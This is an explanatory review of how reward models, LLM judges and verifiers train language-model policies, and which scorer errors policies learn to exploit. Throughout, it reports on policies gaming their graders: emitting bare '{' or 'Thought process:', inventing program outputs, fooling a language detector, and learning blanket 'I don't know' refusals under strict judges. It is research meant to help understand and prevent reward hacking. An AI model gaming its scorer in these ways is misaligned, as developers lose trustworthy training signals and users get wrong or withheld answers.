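# How the amount and detail of automated feedback change what a trained policy exploits

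## How human labels, reward models and LLM judges train a policy

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in training a large language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scorer grades them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For most tasks, developers would prefer a careful person to do the scoring. People are slow and expensive, so a machine usually does it, and the machine makes mistakes. A model that trains against it for long enough can learn to get high scores by exploiting those mistakes instead of doing the task well. Researchers call this reward hacking.

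Machine grading is also cheap. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports a comparison in which AI feedback cost about a tenth as much as human feedback, and a developer can grade millions of answers in a single training run. A developer can separately change how many answers get a score, how detailed the scores are, how many judgments went into building the scorer, and how good the scorer is. Plentiful machine feedback may, in some settings, lead a model to exploit the scorer's mistakes sooner than a small number of human judgments would, but that claim combines the effects of these four factors.

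### The policy and its scorers

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Sampling an answer means drawing one at random according to those probabilities, so the same policy can give many different answers to the same prompt. Training changes the probabilities, but it can only reward answers that the policy samples.

Three kinds of scorer are common. A *reward model* is a network, usually a language model with a new output layer, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers fit it to preference labels, each recording which of two answers somebody preferred. An *LLM judge* is a language model that a developer prompts to score or accept answers. A *verifier* accepts or rejects an answer as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, divides verifiers into programs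 that match a final answer against a key, programs that run the answer (such as unit tests for code), and language models that compare the answer with a reference. An LLM judge that decides whether an answer is correct is therefore also a verifier.

The *proxy reward* is the score the policy trains on. To find out whether a rising proxy reward means better answers, an experimenter needs a second score that the policy never trains on, the *gold reward*. The policy is *overoptimizing* when continued training raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model, in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the experimenters trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. *Which Loopholes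 Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems with an LLM judge as the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, supplied the gold reward by comparing each final answer with the key, and it agreed with a hand audit on 195 of 200 responses. The gold model of Gao and colleagues has no answer key to check against. It is a reward model with its own errors, so a policy that gets a perfect score from it might still give answers that people find disappointing.

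One more measurement comes up constantly. *KL divergence* expresses, in units called nats, how far training has moved the policy from its starting point:

KL = average of log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is a prompt, π is the trained policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and the average is over answers y that the trained policy writes. Zero means no change. At 1 nat, a typical answer from the trained policy is about 2.7 times as likely as it was under π₀. KL measures only how far the policy has moved. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can move without changing either reward, and a small, targeted shift can change its behavior a lot.

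### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO

The simplest way to use a scorer is *best-of-n* selection, which involves no training. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This procedure behaves like a new policy, and for years papers computed its KL divergence from the old one as log n − (n−1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives only an upper bound. The bound is 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If the model has just two equally likely answers, the true value never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is close to correct for long answers, where n draws almost never repeat.

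Best-of-n sampling is a simple case of the problem, because choosing the highest-scoring of n answers favors both good answers and answers that the proxy overrates.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy itself. The policy samples an answer, and the proxy scores it. Another network, the value model, predicts the score. The *advantage* is the actual score minus this prediction. PPO raises the probability of the answer's tokens (word fragments) if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. PPO also clips each update, so once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1 (typically 0.8 to 1.2), pushing it further out brings no gain.

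Language-model developers usually add a penalty for drifting. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where r is the reward model's score and β, which they set to 0.05, fixes the price of drift. They gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind that the reward model saw while they were fitting it. The second reason is a defense against the reward model's errors, since a fitted model's scores deserve less trust the less an answer resembles its data.

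*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score serves as the expected score. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

The division has a large effect. For example, suppose the scorer grades a group of eight answers, giving 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one.

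- If it accepts one answer of the eight, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.35. The accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, and each rejected answer about −0.35.
- If it accepts six, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.46. Each accepted answer gets only about 0.5, and each rejected one about −1.6.
- If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

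Lyu and colleagues write the advantage of an accepted answer in a group of eight as √(7(1−q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. The formula doesn't depend on whether the judge was right. If the judge accepts a wrong answer on a hard prompt and rejects the other seven, that answer gets more than four times the advantage it would get on an easy prompt where five others also pass. Part of this gap comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which some variants of GRPO don't do. According to Gupta and Joshi, one of these variants, Dr. GRPO, drops this step along with a correction for length. Without the division, the two advantages would be 0.875 and 0.25, still a ratio of 3.5.

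GRPO also needs many scores. An answer's advantage depends entirely on how its score compares with those of other answers to the same prompt, so developers often sample far more answers per prompt than they would under PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, which would be very expensive to score with human labelers.

### Three ways to supply the scores

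**People score the answers directly.** This is the most faithful arrangement, but hardly anybody uses it at scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) called it "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Contractors in that study took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. At that pace, a million judgments would take between 800 and 1,400 hours, and comparing essays would take longer because they take longer to read than the clips take to watch.

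**A reward model, fitted to a limited set of labels, scores every answer.** This was the way out that Christiano and colleagues proposed. People compared pairs of clips from less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, a network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the network's predictions. Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summaries of posts on the website Reddit. For each pair of summaries they adjusted the reward model to shrink

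−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, other) )

where σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of one point, for instance, corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring summary. Their dataset holds 64,832 human comparisons. They then ran reinforcement learning for a million episodes, each of which is one summary with one score.

During those million episodes, the reward model scored every summary, just as an LLM judge would have done, and no person scored any. People often describe this arrangement as learning from scarce human feedback, which is misleading because the policy gets frequent scores even though the human labels are scarce. If frequent scoring helps a policy find errors to exploit, a policy that trains on a reward model fitted to human labels gets all of that help.

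Human labels can be plentiful overall but scarce for the answers that a policy writes late in training. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). That comes to roughly 130,000 to 300,000 answers. The reinforcement learning that followed ran for 256,000 episodes, so people had read about as many answers as the policy later trained on. But they had read different answers, mostly from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

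Labels can also come from a language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model for R1 on 66,000 pairs of answers labeled by another of its language models. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because it found that more steps with those rewards may lead to reward hacking. A sister model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps on mathematics, code and logic with rule-based verifiers. The two runs differ in both tasks and scorers, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the number of scored answers does not by itself determine whether reward hacking occurs.

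**An LLM judge scores every answer.** The developer prompts a language model to reward each answer the policy writes, without fitting a reward model first. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calls this direct-RLAIF (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback) and found that it outperformed the usual method of fitting a reward model to the AI's preferences. Lyu and colleagues also use LLM judges directly in their experiments. The judges compare each answer with a reference answer, and the reward depends only on whether they accept or reject it.

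### Four quantities

"More feedback" can mean at least four things.

*Feedback volume* is the number of answers the scorer grades during training. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the policy answers 32 prompts eight times each per step, which gives 256 scored answers per step and 76,800 over a 300-step run. R1-Zero was trained with 512 scored answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total.

*Feedback density* is how many separate scores, or how much information, each answer receives. An accept or reject carries at most one bit, while a mark from one to ten can carry a little over three bits. A scorer can also grade the parts of an answer. *DeepSeekMath* tried a single score at the end of a solution and a score after every reasoning step. With step scores, a ten-step solution receives ten scores instead of one, which raises density tenfold without changing volume.

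*Label budget* is the number of human or gold judgments used to train or update the proxy. It can be zero for a prompted LLM judge. Answer keys are slightly harder to count, because someone had to supply the correct answer to each question, but that answer can then be used to check any number of responses.

*Query budget* is the number of times the proxy may score the policy's answers. In an ordinary run with one scorer, it equals the feedback volume. They differ when three judges score each answer, which triples the queries, or when a developer uses the proxy outside training. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n selection with n up to 60,000, which can use 60,000 queries on one prompt without any training steps.

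| Run | Scorer | Labels behind the scorer | Answers scored in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | reward model | 64,832 human comparisons | about 1 million |
| InstructGPT | reward model | human rankings on about 33,000 prompts | about 256,000 |
| R1-Zero | rule-based verifiers | answer keys and test cases | about 5.3 million |
| Lyu and colleagues | LLM judge | answer key only | 76,800 |

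None of the four measures the quality of individual verdicts, and a developer can collect a large set of verdicts that are worse than those in a much smaller set. Comparisons between cheap machine feedback and scarce human feedback usually vary both the quality and the number of verdicts.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the suspicion about cheap feedback becomes an argument that evidence can bear on:

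1. Judges make errors that a policy can learn to trigger.
2. The more answers a judge scores, the sooner the policy finds those errors.
3. Finer scores reveal more of the errors, or create new ones.
4. Scarce human labels offer fewer openings.

Therefore a policy that trains on cheap, plentiful machine feedback will exploit its scorer sooner than one that trains on scarce human labels.

The claim about judges' errors is the best supported. LLM judges have accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct solutions to mathematics problems. But an error rate alone does not show that a policy can exploit the errors. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which occur regardless of what the answer looks like, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors by producing that property, but it cannot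 learn to trigger random ones.

The claim about volume rests on a sound mechanism. Training reinforces a judge's error only after the policy samples an answer that triggers it and the judge accepts that answer. Scoring more answers creates more occasions for this to happen, and Lyu and colleagues call the expected number of these occasions per step exposure. The mechanism doesn't establish whether volume matters much compared with the policy's habits and the judge's weaknesses. Scored answers also teach the policy to do the task, so a policy that finds an error in less time may still have become good at the task first.

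Denser feedback could increase or reduce exploitation. If a judge scores answers out of ten, a policy can move toward an error in the judge's scoring through small gains, where a yes-or-no verdict would give it no signal. A judge that grades ten steps also has ten chances to be wrong. But grading each step might catch a bad solution that happens to end in the right number.

The claim about human labels is the most likely to be ambiguous. If people score the policy's answers, the policy receives few scores and can exploit only the errors that people make. If a reward model fitted to human labels scores the answers instead, it scores every answer the policy writes, and having few human labels gives it less data to learn from.

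## Which judge errors a policy can learn to exploit

A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers may do little harm in training or may ruin the policy, depending mostly on which wrong answers it accepts.

### Random and systematic errors

Throughout their survey, Gupta and Joshi use the distinction between random and systematic errors from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on the question or the text of the answer. Random errors occur at the same rate throughout training, but the rate of systematic errors can change as the policy changes what it writes, even if the judge stays the same.

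Random errors have a simple effect on the learning signal. Let t be the judge's true-positive rate (the share of right answers it accepts) and f its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). If a share s of the policy's answers to a prompt are right, the average reward in a large group is

f + (t − f)s

A right answer earns t on average, which is (t − f)(1 − s) above the group average. A wrong answer earns f, which is (t − f)s below it. A perfect judge has t = 1 and f = 0, so the two advantages would be 1 − s and −s. Random errors multiply both by the same number,

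J = t − f

which statisticians call Youden's index. The false-positive rate raises every answer's expected reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes that amount. What remains is the true signal, scaled by J.

Take a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so that J = 0.6, and a prompt that the policy gets right a quarter of the time. The average reward is 0.45. Now suppose that a second judge has the same two rates, but its errors on wrong answers are systematic. It accepts every wrong answer that opens with a particular phrase, as 30% of the policy's wrong answers happen to do, and rejects all the others. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantages are:

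| Answer | Perfect judge | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.75 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | −0.25 | −0.15 | +0.55 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

Under random errors, the policy receives 60% of the signal that a perfect judge would give, and that signal still favors correct answers. Under systematic errors, wrong answers that open with the phrase receive the highest reward. If the policy starts opening all its wrong answers with the phrase, the false-positive rate rises to 1 and J falls to −0.1, although the judge hasn't changed. J therefore depends on the answers being scored as well as on the judge, so a developer can't assume that a value measured before training will hold.

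### How much random error a policy tolerates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled how J affects a whole GRPO run. In their model, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. In the example with random errors, the gap is 1.21, against 2.31 for a perfect judge, so training would start at about half speed. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and random errors affect only how long that takes. Training with a judge at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect one. If J is zero the policy drifts, and if J is negative wrong answers come to dominate. When they corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, its accuracy on new problems rose for positive J and fell for negative J.

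Errors do more harm in real runs than in this model, because real runs end after a fixed number of steps and many include the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that with the penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which the policy settles. The errors weaken the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty. The policy still ends up better than it started as long as J is positive.

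The survey by Gupta and Joshi also includes results that J alone doesn't explain. In one experiment, the trainers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so J was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 76% when the rewards were clean. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the trainers reversed 30%, although J was higher, at 0.4. Even when errors are random, a positive J doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. But models tolerate such errors often enough that a high error rate alone is weak evidence that a judge will fail in training.

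### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, scoring 256 answers per step. The gold reward came from an exact check of the arithmetic. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that each model solved on a single try.

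| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
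| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The results fall into three patterns. In a *delay*, the gold reward lags behind that of a clean run but ends up close to it. In a *plateau*, it rises and then levels off well short of the clean run. In a *collapse*, it falls, and in these experiments it fell below where it started. Random errors and systematic rejections caused delays, though OLMo still trailed the clean run by 13.5 points when the verifier rejected a random half of its right answers. Systematic acceptances caused the plateaus and collapses.

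Wrongful rejections did so little damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that fooled the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic.

A policy loses its incentive to improve when the verifier accepts wrong answers. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but incorrect, its false-positive rate approached 1 by about step 50. After that, nearly every answer in a group passed, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from.

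The same mechanism explains the plateau with "Certainly", but not why "python" was so much worse. In both cases the verifier accepted any answer containing the word, so the policy could have added the word to an otherwise normal answer. With "Certainly" it did roughly that, opening with the word and then working through the sum, usually correctly. With "python" it instead wrote a short program for the sum, which it couldn't run, and made up the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it reported −033.054.

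To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the policy's other answers. They then trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. Phrases with a negative one led to collapse if they were common at the start and mostly faded away if they were rare. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had nearly the same negative conditional advantage, but the first appeared in 12.8% of answers before training and the second in 5.9%. The model rewarded for the first phrase ended up repeating its instructions over and over, with a final gold reward of 0.02. The model rewarded for the second stopped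 using the phrase and reached 0.89.

The initial false-positive rate would not have predicted these outcomes. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses only above the right value or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, so its initial false-positive rate was lower than when it accepted both sides, but the policy ended up worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors reward consistently guessing too high or too low. The verifier that accepted a random half of wrong answers had a false-positive rate of 50% from the first step, and it lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points.

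These errors were planted in a simple task, and the verifier made them every time. Still, the main patterns recurred with a 32-billion-parameter model and across three random seeds. The survey by Gupta and Joshi also lists similar collapses with LLM judges whose errors nobody planted. In one run, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers that the judge accepted.

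### Wrongful rejections that spread to a whole category

In the arithmetic task, the policy could avoid a wrongful rejection by changing the form of its answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied a task where the easiest way to avoid a wrongful rejection was to stop answering. Across 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run trained on 750 questions and was tested on another 718 to 750.

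The judges were language models that estimated the probability that each answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability cleared a threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, the main judge accepted 70–80% of answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore tried higher thresholds as well. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

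When a grader made errors about single answers, policies learned to exploit them on the training questions but not on new ones. The clearest test used a grader that rewarded wrong answers according to a hash, a fixed scrambling of the text that no policy could predict. It rewarded 35% of possible wrong answers. After training, it rewarded 83–85% of the wrong answers the policies gave to training questions, so they had memorized what earned a reward. On new questions it rewarded 35–36%, which is chance. Correct verdicts hardly generalized either, as training with graders that had the correct answers improved a policy's answers to new questions by only about one in a hundred.

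When a judge wrongly rejects answers to one kind of question, the policy can learn to stop answering that kind of question, even outside the training set. The training set had 17 questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. At the strictest setting, the main judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. It rejected "Rome", for example, because it gave the answer a 0.96 probability of being correct and the threshold was 0.98. Before training, Llama knew 187 former-state capitals that were not in the training set. After training, it answered "I don't know" to 98% of those questions but still answered 99% of the questions about present-day capitals.

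Strictness alone accounts for part of this loss. Random rejections that made Llama say "I don't know" about equally often still made it lose about half of the former-state capitals. To control for strictness, Yue and Vance used a lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key would, and changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers by hand. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. There were only three runs of each kind, but Llama refused far more of these capitals in every run with the twelve rejected than in any run with them accepted. The policies said "I don't know" to 8% of all new questions when the twelve were accepted and 6% when they were rejected, so a developer watching the overall refusal rate would have missed the change.

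The policy also treated former and present-day states more differently than its judge did. One of the strict judges rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained on that judge's verdicts refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

Yue and Vance tried a panel of five judges that decided by majority vote, but it didn't fix the problem. At the strictest setting, the panel rejected eleven of the twelve answers for Qwen and ten for Llama. The Qwen policy then refused 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused 95%. The judges tended to make the same mistakes. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A looser panel rejected only two of the twelve answers for Qwen and four for Llama,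 but Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with it.

The judge here wrongly rejects correct answers, so the policy isn't cheating in the usual sense of earning reward for wrong ones. It answers "I don't know" for half a point because that is the most it can get when the judge gives no credit for a correct answer that deserved a point. This distorts what the policy says but leaves its knowledge mostly intact. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policies trained with strict judges gave the right capital for 90–95% of the questions they had refused.

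The study covers short factual questions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, held near their starting point by a strong KL penalty. Whether the same thing happens with essays or long conversations is unknown. At the lenient setting, the loss also varied a lot between judges. Llama lost about 40% of the former-state capitals with two of the four judges, and 3% and 7% with the other two.

### Errors in a test suite that developers actually use

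Some systematic errors neither spread nor grow. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the tests that come with MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises. Each exercise has about three tests, which some wrong programs pass, while an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extended tests in another five. Zhang fixed the main comparison and its criteria before collecting the data.

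The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but policies trained with them scored only 0.20 points worse on new exercises under the extended tests (95% upper bound 0.75 points). False positives stayed near 15% of the rewarded programs from the first quarter of training to the last. They didn't grow over 800 steps in two other small models either, though for one of those the experiment was too small to rule out a modest rise.

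Zhang audited all 2,821 of these false positives and found that about 48% contained real bugs, which means more than a thousand rewards went to incorrect code. Most of the others had causes such as faulty extended tests or test inputs that the exercise didn't allow.

Those rewards apparently taught the policy little, possibly because of how GRPO computes advantages. When a correct program and a wrong one in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so nothing favors the wrong one. In about 12% of the groups with any passing program, every program that passed was a false positive, so only wrong programs got positive advantage. Even there, the policy didn't converge on a single exploit. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the weak tests let them through.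 Zhang calls this selection of existing errors rather than learned exploitation.

In Yue and Vance's hash experiment, by contrast, the policies did memorize rewarded wrong answers to training questions. This may be because a short factual answer can be the same few words every time, which makes it easy to reinforce, while a wrong program comes out differently on each attempt. Neither study tested this explanation. Both found almost no effect on new questions, and in both the errors were specific to particular questions and shared no visible feature. Zhang's result comes from short exercises and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that a stronger model trained for longer would also fail to exploit such gaps.

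### What makes an error learnable

Yue and Vance compared errors by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. The ratio was 0.01 for errors placed by a hash. For wrongful rejections, it was 0.04 when they fell on a random half of each type of question, and 0.77 to 0.87 when they fell on whole types that the policy could identify. For a grader that rewarded long wrong answers, it was 0.67. Only the errors with high ratios depended on a feature that the policy could detect, either in the question or in its own answer.

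To exploit a false positive, the policy must also produce the feature that triggers it often enough, because training rewards only answers that the policy samples. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" test with an instruction-tuned model that never wrote the word during training, so the false-positive rate stayed at zero and the run looked like one with a perfect verifier. Some features are hard to produce, such as a length within a certain range. When the verifier accepted any answer in such a range, its false-positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3, and the policy exploited the error more when the range was wide or close to the length it was already writing.

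Finally, the feature has to bring a high reward compared with doing the task. When adding "python" got a wrong answer passed only half the time, the policies stopped exploiting the word and learned the arithmetic almost as fast as in a clean run. Right answers with the word always passed, so solving the problem still doubled the reward. When the word worked 80% of the time, the Qwen run started to collapse and then partly recovered.

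Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a formal condition for exploitation to grow. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer and also some wrong ones. Let g, h and n be the directions in which to change the policy's parameters to make right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers, respectively, more likely. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. At any moment, training increases q exactly when

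(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that favor right answers over rejected ones also favor accepted wrong answers over right ones. It can be negative, in which case learning the task works against the exploit. The second term is never negative, and for given g and h it grows with q, so exploitation can reinforce itself. J can't be negative for a verifier that accepts every right answer, but Moya and colleagues show that training can still reduce correctness. This happens when the shift toward accepted wrong answers outweighs the gain from more answers being accepted.

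A developer provably can't tell from the training record alone whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. With the same verifier, the verdicts and updates would follow the same pattern whether every accepted answer was right or some were wrong. Even with a complete log of the run, the developer would need outside information to find the errors.

That information can be fairly easy to get. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and checked which ones passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. The results predicted where false positives would appear in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Yue and Vance suggest taking the answers an untrained policy gives in nearly all of its samples, since about nine in ten of those answers are right, and counting the judge's rejections for each kind of question. For Llama, a similar count using known right answers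 had a rank correlation of 0.65 with how often the policy later refused each kind of question under strict judges. The correlation was only 0.14 at the lenient setting, where there were too few refusals to rank.

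## How many scored answers it takes to find a blind spot

An LLM judge can have a *blind spot*, a kind of answer it consistently scores wrongly, without a policy ever exploiting it. Before training, Lyu and colleagues tested both the judge and the policy to predict which blind spot the policy would exploit first and roughly when. Their formula is the most precise version of the claim that a policy exploits a blind spot sooner when the judge scores more answers. But they tested only the other two factors in the formula and kept the number of answers per step the same in every run.

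### Exposure

Suppose the judge scores N answers per training step, and a share p of them follow some pattern, such as consisting of nothing but "{". This share is the policy's *propensity* for the pattern. If those answers are wrong and the judge accepts a share f of them, the pattern earns on average

exposure = N × p × f

rewards per step.

For example, one policy in the study answered "{" about 2.5% of the time and "Thought process:" about 0.7% of the time. Its judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. With 256 answers per step, the exposures were 4.3 for "{" and 1.5 for "Thought process:". The policy exploited "{" first, at step 40, though someone who had tested only the judge would have expected it to exploit "Thought process:" first.

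Lyu and colleagues supposed that exploitation takes off once a pattern has earned a roughly fixed number of rewards, R. The pattern with the highest exposure would then get there first, at about

onset ≈ R / (N × p × f)

where the *onset* is the training step at which exploitation passes a set threshold. On this account, doubling the number of answers per step halves the onset. The total number of answers scored by then, R / (p × f), stays the same, so the policy gets there in fewer steps but not in fewer answers.

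### Seeding the patterns

Small models rarely write such answers unprompted. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model that Lyu and colleagues trained, wrote 174,760 answers, of which only 19 fit any of 14 known patterns, such as stray symbols, random characters, fake system messages and bare claims that the answer was correct.

They therefore raised the propensities on purpose. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate 2,000 of its own correct solutions, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated the doses so that every pattern appeared once at each dose. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern stayed the same across the three versions while the policy's propensity changed, so they could separate the effects of the two.

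The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges, including three control runs without seeded patterns. Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. A pattern counted as exploited if the share of wrong, accepted answers that followed it rose by at least five percentage points and was still that high at the next test.

Policies exploited seeded patterns in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs it had neither. Exploitation also rose with dose in the runs with the four main judges. Policies exploited none of the 112 patterns seeded at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest, though this trend narrowly missed statistical significance.

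The timing also roughly fitted the formula. Doubling the exposure about halved the time to onset. Each pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by onset, which is a wide range given that the formula predicts a fixed number. The early onsets came partly because training makes an exploit more common, so the patterns exploited earliest earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate.

Six further runs set the two factors against each other. Each run had only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In four runs the pattern with the lower exposure had the higher false-positive rate, and in the other two it had the higher propensity. The policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first in all six. Lyu and colleagues had recorded a range of steps for each onset in advance, and all six onsets fell within their ranges, but the ranges were wide: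 for an onset predicted at step 82, the range was 44 to 153.

The product is clearly better than either factor alone at predicting which pattern a policy exploits first. Its advantage is smaller when predicting whether a policy will exploit a given pattern at all. In a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern, the exploited one has the higher exposure 97% of the time and the higher false-positive rate 94% of the time. The 12 runs also started from only three seeded policies, all versions of one small model.

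No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. That cutoff probably reflects the length of the runs rather than a safe level of exposure. By the fitted formula, a pattern with an exposure of 1 would take off around step 280, just before training ended.

### Why exploitation came only on hard prompts

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, which the original model had solved five to seven times in eight, although some patterns in those runs had exposures as high as 9.4. The judges accepted 14.7% of the pattern answers in both sets, so they weren't stricter on the easy problems.

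The difference comes from the other answers in each GRPO group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard problem. Rejected exploits count as well, and they pull the pattern down. If the judge accepts a share q of all the policy's answers, a pattern's average advantage is roughly

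(f − q) / √( q(1 − q) )

The average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's typical answer. One judge accepted "Thought process:" 61% of the time. On the hard problems, where q was 0.20, the average advantage would be about +1.0. It would be slightly negative on the easy problems, where q was 0.64, and training would gradually remove the phrase. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this advantage by propensity, the product separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did. They caution that their hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which could account for some of the gap.

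Exposure counts only the rewards an exploit earns, not the penalties it receives when the judge rejects it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, reached a similar conclusion in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. They trained a network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its false-positive rate stayed constant. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

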